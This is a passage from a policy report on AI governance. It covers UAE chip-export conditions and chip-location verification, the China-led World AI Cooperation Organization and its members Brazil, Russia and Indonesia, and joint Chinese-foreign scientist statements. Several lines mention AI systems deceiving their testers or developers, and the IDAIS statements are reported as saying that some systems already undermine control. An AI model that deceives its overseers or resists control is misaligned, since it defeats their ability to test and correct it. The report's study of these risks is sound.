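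1. The exporter identifies the final recipient and every end user. All of them must be on an approved list, which consists of UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. The eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
2. If everyone is on the list, the exporter can ship the chips without a licence. If anyone is missing, the exporter must apply for one. Emirati state-owned companies and government contractors do not count as government agencies.
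3. A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.
4. The exporter must still obey separate American rules on forbidden uses and users, which the approved list does not override.

G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. By then, they must either "become U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. Neither Saudi Arabia nor any other country in the Middle East has comparable status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

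The 2025 agreement may also limit the number of chips. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* describes a reported quota of 500,000 a year, with 20% for G42. G42's share would fill about 200 MW of capacity a year.

G42 must run the chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under both governments' guidance. In this environment, G42 screens staff, restricts physical and remote access, keeps the regulated chips separate from other systems, and records how people use them. Humain's security arrangements are less well documented.

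Several restrictions are aimed at China. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, so it cannot avoid the controls by opening an office in Dubai. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE. Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that when the United States expresses concern about transactions with China, the UAE "has worked to address those concerns".

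### Using the conditions to verify an agreement

Any agreement to limit AI development would need a way to find out how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, who controls them and what they are computing. American officials want to know much the same things about chips in the Gulf because they worry about China getting access to them.

In February 2026, G42 proposed a system that would go further than the existing controls and give regulators a continuous view of where the chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also intends to track computing work cryptographically, down to individual tokens. The company had only announced its intention when Helberg prematurely called this a voluntary pilot that could give American policymakers "total transparency". Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*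 (2026) reports that in April the State Department still described G42 and its American partners as "exploring" the shared view of the chips.

G42 did not explain in its announcement how it would check a chip's location, but one known method relies on the speed of light. Each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sends the number, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. This is precise enough to show that a chip in Abu Dhabi has not been moved to Shenzhen, but not to identify the building it is in.

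Inspectors could then compare the answers with sales records and count the machines in person. *Governing the Hardware Substrate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes these physical and cryptographic checks, along with tamper-resistant records of what large clusters are doing.

Those records are essential because a modern cluster could quickly pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. A GB300 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so for the 35,000 chips that G42 could buy in 2025, the time needed to reach the limit is

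10²⁴ / (35,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 29,000 seconds, or about eight hours

Even the roughly 470 chips in Humain's Nvidia cloud could do it in 25 days. An inspector who visited every few months could confirm that the chips were there, but not whether someone had broken the limit between visits.

### What the checks would miss

The system covers only registered chips, so it would not detect smuggled or Chinese ones, and the UAE's plan to disperse its data centres would make unregistered sites harder to find. Satellite estimates like the one for Horinger would also be less reliable for an underground data centre, because its owner can hide much of the cooling equipment.

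Records of use also have gaps. Counting tokens is a natural way to monitor a chatbot service, which produces text for each request, but it is less suited to detecting training, which produces a new set of weights. Training a large model leaves other traces, such as thousands of chips exchanging data for days, but a developer could divide the work into smaller jobs or describe it as something else. Inspectors would need to see some of the code and data to be sure, and companies guard both closely.

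Checks on customers can also fail, because a Chinese developer could rent chips through a third-country company that has no obvious Chinese owner. For sales of H200 chips to China, the American government requires a list of intended remote users, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A similar list for the Gulf would help, but only if someone checked who owned or controlled each user listed.

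Checks on chips cannot reveal whether a model is dangerous or where its weights have gone. Someone could train a model within the rules, then copy the weights onto a drive and run them in another country. Detecting either problem would require tests of the model itself and good security around its weights.

The Gulf system also has a political problem, because G42 would report to American regulators under American export law. Beijing would have little reason to accept those reports as evidence that the United States and its partners were keeping a promise. The licence conditions also do not cover American companies' data centres in the United States. For a global agreement, an international body or inspectors from both sides would have to see the records, and data centres in Texas would need the same monitoring as those in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf system could supply the technology and some practical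 experience, but it would need new governance.

### Who makes the decisions

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan is probably the most powerful person in Emirati AI. He is the president's brother and the national security adviser, and he controls the AI company G42. An Emirati decision to restrict AI development would therefore affect a company controlled by one of the main people making that decision.

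Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI since 2017, is the government's best-known voice on the subject. In 2023 he warned against regulating AI too heavily, comparing it to the Ottoman Empire's long ban on the printing press, which he said held the region back. The comparison is a fair warning about fear of new technology, but AI systems, unlike printing presses, could deceive the people who test them.

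Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has spoken plainly about choosing between Washington and Beijing. In December 2023, when American officials were worried about G42's Chinese suppliers, he told the *Financial Times*: "We cannot work with both sides." Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the country was "all in on the United States" in AI. By October 2026, Xiao was presenting AI services as a future Emirati export.

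Tareq Amin, who runs Humain, is an executive like Xiao. His statements about the company's 2026 projects concern speed, scale and customer demand. Eric Xing, the president of MBZUAI, is a machine-learning scientist. Under Xing, the university has published the training data and code of some models as well as their weights, which lets outside researchers study how a model came to behave as it does. This helps safety research but also makes the models easier to copy and modify.

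When Emirati officials and executives talk about safeguards, they usually mean keeping chips secure. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the United Arab Emirates*, Al Otaiba (2026) said that AI should be "protected by strong safeguards and guided by shared standards", but he was talking about joining a supply-chain group. Talal Al Kaissi, G42's head of global affairs, wants to build "trust, verification, and responsible stewardship" into computing hardware. Neither was talking about loss of control or biological weapons. The UAE and Saudi Arabia at least acknowledged such risks by signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but nobody with comparable influence in either country seems to have pressed the issue as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have in China.

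### How much bargaining power does hosting bring?

The UAE has shown that it can get the US government to change its rules. Earlier administrations refused it easy access to the best chips because they feared leaks to China. By July 2026 it had better access than Israel. In return it had offered, among other things, support in the war with Iran and a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. American developers also want sites where they can get electricity quickly, and once they have put billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi, they will lobby to keep relations friendly.

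Hosts may also help write the technical rules. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the UAE proposed G42's tracking system to the other members of Pax Silica. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, predicts that such coalitions will depend increasingly on this kind of verification. If partners adopt the Emirati design, later inspectors may have to rely on the data it records.

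But the UAE's dependence on the United States is greater. BIS can let G42's approval lapse in April 2027 without new legislation or anyone else's agreement. The UAE could hardly turn to China instead, because it has promised to cut those ties and China is itself short of advanced chips. Chips also age quickly, so a country that lost access to new ones for two or three years would be left with an outdated data centre. Saudi Arabia is in an even weaker position. If Washington withheld licences, Humain would have a gigawatt of grid connections but very few chips to use the power.

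On safety rules, the evidence favours the sceptical view. The UAE has succeeded only in getting more chips on easier terms, which American companies also wanted. Nobody has tested whether it could win a concession those companies opposed, such as safety tests before a model runs in Abu Dhabi, and there is no sign that it intends to ask for one.

The hosts would have more power to obstruct an agreement. The United States can stop exporting chips, but it can't easily switch off those already installed, and inspectors can't enter an Emirati data centre without permission. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, a Gulf state with several gigawatts of installed chips could let developers continue there. It would risk losing future supplies and American protection, so it might not be strongly tempted. But the risk of obstruction grows with every gigawatt installed, and it would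 be much easier to write inspection rights into the export licences now, while the Gulf states still need most of their chips.

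## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its members Brazil, Russia and Indonesia

Most members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are developing countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The published member list doesn't include the United States, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia or any EU country. China is the only member with frontier developers, so WAICO can't limit frontier development by itself, but it could influence which models, standards and safety tests a large part of the world adopts.

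### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes Shanghai as the provisional choice for its headquarters at the time. No country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony almost a year later, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global reports that the plan moved faster after China and Zambia promoted AI training for developing countries at the UN in New York.

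Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The officials they sent give some idea of how their governments saw it. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Vladimir Putin, and Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs.

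Dominica signed on 30 July. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reported.

These countries are not yet legally members, because the agreement takes effect only after three states have ratified it. China's legislature was the first to do so, on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Other countries may take much longer. Brazil's constitution, for example, requires Congress to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it.

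### Organs, votes and money

In the most detailed published account of the agreement, the international law professor Magliveras (2026) explains that any state may apply to join and that the Council, in which all members sit, approves applications. The Council meets in plenary session every year, elects a chairperson and makes the decisions, which a Secretariat carries out. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a technical committee on safety without amending the treaty.

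The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only those 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough. China has no veto under this rule.

The rule works badly if few states ratify. Magliveras points out that with three members, two would make a quorum and one could pass a decision alone. This would require the other to abstain, since two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two. Even so, an organisation of China and two partners could adopt rules and choose staff before most signatories had a vote.

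Members will pay annual contributions according to the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses, with possible adjustments for a country's level of development. WAICO can also earn revenue from "cooperative projects". It may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Chinese AI companies could therefore become donors, and the Council would make a political judgement about whether a donation distorts those purposes.

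### How much of the agreement concerns safety

One of WAICO's four purposes is for members to address AI's risks together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. The other three are to make AI available to everyone, create open and non-discriminatory conditions for developing it, and narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. All four apply only to civilian AI.

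The organisation's six functions are mostly about access:

- matching countries that need AI products or services with those that can supply them;
- training people and building up institutions;
- aligning AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- joint research and an open-source ecosystem;
- promoting global AI governance, in step with the UN;
- working with other international organisations.

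Of the listed tasks, aligning rules and standards could matter most for safety. If the members agreed on how to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, they could all require that test for models their governments buy. Chinese developers would have good reason to comply, because much of their growth depends on foreign customers. But the list does not include testing models, reporting incidents or inspecting data centres, so the Council would have to base any such work on general phrases about risk and best practice.

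The organization's support for open source could undermine safety in some cases, because its functions include no exception for models whose weights would be dangerous to release.

Officials' plans also emphasize cooperation with developing countries. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, an office that monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists three priorities for WAICO's first years: training and technology for developing countries, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South.

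### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping announced the new organisation on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. He called it a response to the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also promised better laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe and controllable. He called for measures against loss of control in the same speech, but his specific promises were about development.

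The best known of these is 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years for people from developing countries (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). Xi also offered to set up centres for AI applications with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and to provide 30 countries with Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system.

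If China gave all 5,000 places to the other 37 signatories, each would get about 27 a year. That is far too few to create an AI industry, but it could make a real difference to a small regulator, which might have only a few people who understand how language models work. The value for safety would depend on the syllabus. Most countries are short of people who can test models for dangerous capabilities, so a course on that would help them, whereas a course on deploying Chinese models would mainly help Chinese companies.

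Foreign leaders in Shanghai also mostly asked for access to AI. Hun Manet, Cambodia's prime minister, wanted advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, came closest to proposing a safety programme. According to Caixin Global, he called for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. WAICO could work on such standards, but mutual recognition would have little effect on frontier models unless the United States took part.

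### Brazil

Among the members, Brazil differs most from China in its approach to AI. Its main AI bill starts from the rights of people affected by AI systems, and its politicians argue openly about how much the country should depend on foreign technology companies, including Chinese ones.

Brazil has no company near the frontier of AI development. Its best-known language models are the Sabiá series from Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas. Maritaca started by training Meta's Llama further on Portuguese text. This inexpensive method gives good results in Brazilian law, exams and everyday language, but the model's general ability still comes largely from the foreign developer.

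The government wants to change that with the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024 to 2028. Yao Xu (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, puts the investment at R$23 billion, or about $4 billion. That is more than three times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, though the two totals may not include the same kinds of funding. More than half of Brazil's total, almost R$14 billion, is for innovation in companies, and nearly R$6 billion is for infrastructure and development. One aim is to have one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. The plan sets aside about R$103 million for regulation and governance, less than 0.5% of the total.

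For now, Brazilian scientists rely mainly on Santos Dumont, a public supercomputer in Petrópolis that is far too small to train a frontier model. Foreign companies will build the largest data centres. In December 2025 TikTok announced an investment of more than R$200 billion, almost nine times the budget of the national AI plan, in a site at Pecém, on the north-eastern coast, where wind power is plentiful. TikTok, which is Chinese-owned, may become one of the largest owners of computing power in Brazil, where American companies dominate the cloud market.

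#### The AI bill

In 2022 Brazil's Senate asked a commission of 18 jurists to draft an AI law. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of the country's highest courts, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a data protection scholar at the University of Brasília, wrote its report. The commission's draft became Bill 2338 of 2023. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

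Like the EU's AI Act, the Senate's version sorts systems by risk. It would ban some uses, including social scoring by public authorities, systems that predict crimes from people's personalities, and autonomous weapons. Police could use live facial recognition in public places only in circumstances listed in the bill. High-risk uses, such as those in hiring, education, healthcare and the courts, would remain legal but carry extra duties.

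A person affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation of a decision, contest it and request human review. So if software rejected someone's application for a public benefit, the agency could not justify the rejection just by citing the software's score. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to R$50 million per violation or 2% of turnover in Brazil.

The bill would also require developers of general-purpose systems with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk before putting them on the market. But the senators defined systemic risk through effects on fundamental rights, so a regulator would probably look first at discrimination or election manipulation. The regulator could stretch the definition to cover a model that helps people make pathogens, since that threatens the right to life. Loss of control is harder to fit under the definition, particularly because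 the bill exempts research and testing before release, when a model might already deceive its developers.

Brazilian industry groups objected that the bill would burden local companies that are already behind. They persuaded the senators to take the recommendation algorithms of social networks off the high-risk list. Digital rights groups regretted this, since those algorithms affect more Brazilians than almost any other AI system. The Senate's version would also make developers disclose which copyrighted works they trained on and pay the owners. Musicians and publishers support this, while developers say it would make training in Brazil more expensive than elsewhere. The developers are probably right, and a start-up like Maritaca would find it harder to pay than Google would.

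#### Digital sovereignty and views of risk

Brazil's conflicts with American companies made the sovereignty debate much sharper. In August 2024 the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes suspended the social network X nationwide for defying court orders. In July 2025 President Trump cited Brazil's treatment of American social media companies among his reasons for a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. Many Brazilians concluded that a country without its own digital infrastructure could not be sure of enforcing its own laws.

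Brazil's government and its critics disagree about how to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. The government has moved public data to a "sovereign cloud" in state-owned data centres. Critics such as the sociologist Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira argue that Brazil remains a digital colony as long as foreign companies supply the technology. Buying from China as well as America would give Brazil more bargaining power with each, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers.

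President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva is the most influential Brazilian voice on AI, and he mostly talks about power. Yao Xu notes that he has repeatedly criticised large technology companies for monopolising it. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who is well known in Brazil, says that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent and rejects the idea that it could match the human brain. Brazil has a link to research on catastrophic risk through André de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo who sat on the advisory panel of Bengio's first international report. But no Brazilian as influential as Schertel Mendes seems to have made catastrophic risk a priority.

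Brazil could be a useful advocate for safety in WAICO. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, it has good relations with both Europe and China, and its legislators have already accepted that some uses of AI should be illegal. At present, though, it would probably use that position to argue for rights, competition and access.

### Russia

Russia's strongest developers are Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and the internet company Yandex. In November 2025 Sberbank published the weights of a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, about 36 billion of which are active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the model would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 4.6 trillion tokens. Developers now normally train models of this size on more tokens than that, so a global halt would affect Russia directly, even though it is well behind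 China.

Yandex started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the open Qwen weights of the Chinese company Alibaba instead of from scratch. Putin has said that Russia cannot depend on foreign models for critical purposes, but using downloaded weights is less risky than using a foreign company's hosted service, because Alibaba can't take the weights back.

Sanctions make chips the bigger problem. Yandex's Chervonenkis, which for years was Russia's highest-ranked supercomputer, has 1,592 Nvidia A100s. Together they have about the arithmetic performance of 500 H100s, or less than 1% of the estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger. Russian companies have other clusters and get some chips through third countries, but they can't buy from Nvidia openly, and China has few good chips to spare.

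Russia's main policy document is a national strategy to 2030, which Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024. The government has relied heavily on voluntary commitments, above all a code of ethics that the big companies signed in October 2021. One article of the code, on recursive self-improvement, recommends that developers cooperate to identify attempts to build "strong" AI and prevent the threats it might bring. The article also puts the use of such AI under state control. Chinese regulators did not discuss recursive self-improvement as prominently until 2026.

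The article may have little effect in practice. Companies face no penalty for breaking the code, and the most influential people, such as Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, promote AI as part of their jobs. Andrei Neznamov, who has led work on the code, also comes from Sberbank. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, a view that gives little reason for restraint.

WAICO gives Russia a seat while most Western-led forums exclude it. Standards also matter to Russia. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists technical standards, interoperability and open source first among WAICO's functions. Six RCC members joined WAICO at the start. Because WAICO covers only civilian AI, Russia accepted no limits on its use of AI in Ukraine.

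### Indonesia

Indonesia's best-known model is Sahabat-AI, which the telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched in November 2024. They adapted open models from Meta and Google to Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese, and later added a version with 70 billion parameters. The two companies did not have to pay for training from scratch, and users get a model that handles their languages better than most foreign ones.

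Indosat's subsidiary Lintasarta rents out Nvidia chips, and foreign investors are building data centres on the island of Batam, near Singapore. The American licensing rule of November 2026 gives the Indonesian government a reason to consider Chinese chips, but also a reason not to alarm Washington by moving too close to China.

Indonesia's national AI strategy dates from 2020 and runs to 2045. Its five priorities are health, public administration, education and research, food security, and transport and cities. An official circular in 2023 added ethical guidelines that are voluntary for companies, and in August 2025 the communications ministry published a draft national roadmap.

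Indonesia's government has been tougher when it saw harm. In January 2026 it became the first to block Grok, xAI's chatbot, because users were making sexual images of real people with it. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called such deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. The government restored access about three weeks later, after X promised improvements. Indonesia can therefore use its large market to get concessions from an American developer, but only by blocking an online service. Blocking would not stop people from running a model whose weights they had downloaded.

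Hammam Riza, who leads the national AI research network KORIKA, represented Indonesia on the advisory panel of Bengio's first report. Riza works mainly on getting government, industry and universities to build AI together. Meutya and her deputy, Nezar Patria, speak mainly about deepfakes, fraud, children and technological dependence. These are reasonable priorities for a country with few developers but millions of users, but they make Indonesia unlikely to bring up biological weapons or loss of control in the Council unless someone else does first.

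### WAICO beside BRICS and the United Nations

The BRICS group issued its own AI statement before WAICO existed. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, under Lula's chairmanship, its leaders called for the UN to remain at the centre of AI governance and, as Yao Xu notes, rejected fragmentation and duplication. They also wanted limits on excessive data collection and fair payment for people whose work trains AI, both familiar Brazilian concerns.

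WAICO is hard to reconcile fully with that statement, because a new organisation with its own standards work duplicates some existing work, even if its members promise to support the UN. The Chinese answer is that existing arrangements leave a gap. A commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily* (2026) argues that governance lags behind the fast-moving technology and that developing countries are badly under-represented.

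Magliveras mentions that some analysts see WAICO as an offshoot of BRICS, which the membership only partly supports. Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Iran and Indonesia belong to both, but BRICS members India, Egypt and the UAE are not on SESEC's list for WAICO. India also chaired BRICS in 2026. BRICS leaders adopt statements by consensus, so they cannot endorse WAICO's rules unless India agrees.

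The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group, is more receptive to China. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a declaration on AI from the leaders of nine countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Pakistan. All nine countries have also signed the WAICO agreement. The declaration does not name the leader of India, the SCO's tenth member.

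All UN members can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance without signing or ratifying a treaty. The General Assembly created the dialogue and a scientific panel in August 2025, and the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limits both to non-military AI. Governments met for the first session in Geneva in July 2026, a week before the WAICO ceremony, and are due to meet again in New York in 2027.

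| | WAICO | BRICS leaders | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 38 signatories | Large emerging economies, including India | All UN members |
| Form | Treaty organisation with its own staff | Joint statements | Yearly meeting |
| How it decides | Consensus, or two-thirds of votes | Consensus | Discussion and a summary by the chairs |
| United States taking part | No | No | Yes |
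| Main emphasis | Access, training, standards | Development, UN leadership, data and payment | Exchange between all governments |

The Dialogue brings the important governments together but can't compel them to act. According to a Reuters report cited by TNW, the Americans argued in Geneva that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese presented their cheap open models as a public good. Magliveras expects no binding rules from the UN and thinks WAICO could fill the gap. If the Council adopted detailed principles, governments at the Dialogue would find them hard to ignore because there would be few other texts to discuss.

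That is possible, but principles that most governments have never debated would win little support from the United States, and the founding purposes are too broad to show what the Council would write. WAICO is more likely to come to the Dialogue with positions its members have already agreed on.

### A voice for excluded states or a Chinese bloc?

Supporters of WAICO argue that it gives a say to countries that others have left out. Guterres made the general argument in Shanghai: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Xu (2025), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presented the organisation as a way to rethink international arrangements as technological divisions deepen.

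The membership supports this view. Of the 37 countries that SESEC lists, only China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration. The other 33 had no part in the meeting where governments first discussed frontier risks together. Of the 37, only Kenya joined the network of AI safety institutes that followed. An AI system that helps someone make a pathogen threatens people in Mozambique and Laos too, so their governments had good reason to want a forum.

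SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's population, but UN population figures suggest about 40%. China accounts for more than two-fifths of that, and the other 36 members together have less than a quarter of the world's population. Large developing countries such as India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Mexico are not members, so WAICO can speak for many developing countries but not for the developing world as a whole.

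Hárs (2026), an international lawyer at a Hungarian public university, takes the more sceptical view in *WAICO emerges*. Hárs argues that China works through existing organisations where it can gain influence and creates parallel ones, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where Western states refuse to give up control. Hárs expects WAICO to let China shape AI rules to suit its own interests, and notes that official statements about the organisation hardly mention human rights.

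Several facts fit this account. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and ratified first. Members include Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Myanmar, whose governments have few other partners, but no large Western ally. The supply and demand platform would suit Chinese companies, because no other member has as much AI to sell. Malaysia already depends on China for its national AI system, which Yao Xu describes as running on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. Yao Xu presents this as sovereignty, and Malaysia does control the data, but it will still need the next generation of chips from China.

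Debt to China explains less about which countries joined than Hárs suggests. Hárs writes that Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice but to sign because they owe China so much for infrastructure. But only 13 African states have signed, and Angola, which has borrowed more from China than any other African country, is not one of them. Thailand has not joined either, though its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. Governments seem to have been able to refuse without much trouble.

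The members have not chosen one side, either. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Indonesia is applying to join the OECD. Brazil's AI bill borrows more from the EU's approach than from China's.

WAICO's voting rules are better for small members than those of the AIIB, where China holds about a quarter of the votes and can block the most important decisions. In WAICO, China would need allies to block anything. But the AIIB's founders included Britain, Germany and France, which pressed it to follow established standards, and WAICO has no comparable group. China's influence in WAICO will come more from its money, its experts and the drafts it can prepare when smaller delegations have nobody to write their own than from its vote.

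The agreement allows a fairly open organisation, but the membership makes Chinese leadership very likely. WAICO was still settling its leadership in the months after the ceremony, and the first appointments should show which matters more. Members would have a real chance to change Chinese proposals if the Secretariat had senior staff from Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa and a budget that did not depend on Beijing.

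Chinese leadership could even be useful for AI safety. If Beijing decided that models should pass tests for cyber and biological misuse, it could promote those tests much faster through WAICO than through the UN, and Chinese companies would be affected first. The danger is that Beijing would promote its existing tests instead. A standard based on China's current *anquan* rules would lead regulators in dozens of countries to check chatbots for forbidden political content, and they could wrongly believe they had dealt with AI safety.

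## Joint statements by Chinese and foreign scientists

If WAICO's members wanted safety tests that go beyond China's current ones, they could build on joint texts that Chinese and foreign scientists have published since 2023. These texts cover what AI systems should never do and how developers should test them. The main ones are the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the Singapore Consensus, the *International AI Safety Report*, and two reports from the World Internet Conference.

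### Signing, contributing and advising

Only the IDAIS statements carry signatures. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started the dialogues in October 2023, and the Safe AI Forum runs them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories of the Shanghai statement of July 2025. Fifteen worked at Chinese organisations. They include Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun and two people from CAICT. Zhou Bowen took part and his laboratory helped host the event. He is not on the list, but two of his researchers are.

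Nobody from an institution in India, Brazil, the Gulf, Russia or Indonesia signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. IDAIS connects China with the West and Singapore, but not with the other emerging powers.

Singapore's government invited a wider group to its meeting in May 2026, which drew more than 100 people from 13 countries, compared with 11 countries the year before, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese organisations: Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zhou, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI. Staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as did an official from India's technology ministry and an employee of the UAE's G42.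 Participants commented on drafts, and the writers looked for points of broad agreement, so contributors don't necessarily accept every line. The text describes itself as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the most official backing, but its advisers committed to the least. Governments and international organisations nominated the advisory panel, and Bengio and colleagues list Zeng Yi, India's Balaraman Ravindran, Indonesia's Hammam Riza and Brazil's André de Carvalho among its members. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers decided what to do with it. Only one writer worked at a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI. The eighteen companies that reviewed drafts included G42 and the main American developers, but no Chinese company. This is a serious gap in a report about frontier AI, because DeepSeek and Zhipu know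 things about their models that outsiders don't.

The two World Internet Conference reports, by contrast, had many Chinese companies among their contributors but no American frontier developer. Zeng led both with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, and Qiao Qian of Renmin University in Beijing joined them for the second. Contributors to the first, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), included Anna Abramova of the Moscow State Institute of International Relations and Edson Prestes of a Brazilian federal university. Its writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. That may explain why the report criticises "some countries" for export controls and technological blockades, a complaint that some foreign contributors may not share. The 2026 report states that its conclusions do not represent the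 position of any individual, institution or country.

### How the IDAIS statements have changed

The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known proposal. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. It also calls for a ban on systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

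Six months later, in Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for emergency agreements between states and independent research on verification. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. States could deny market access to those that broke global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

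The scientists' statement in Shanghai said that some existing AI systems already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI points out that earlier statements had described loss of control as mostly a future risk. The signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring, set red lines that other countries could verify, and invest in systems that are safe by design. They also proposed that an international body coordinate standards and verification.

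The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, was mainly about AI-driven attacks by criminals and terrorists. The full statement, in English and Chinese, appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin: preventing widespread harm to society from AI-driven attacks"). The scientists predicted that within a year, groups with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states once had. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

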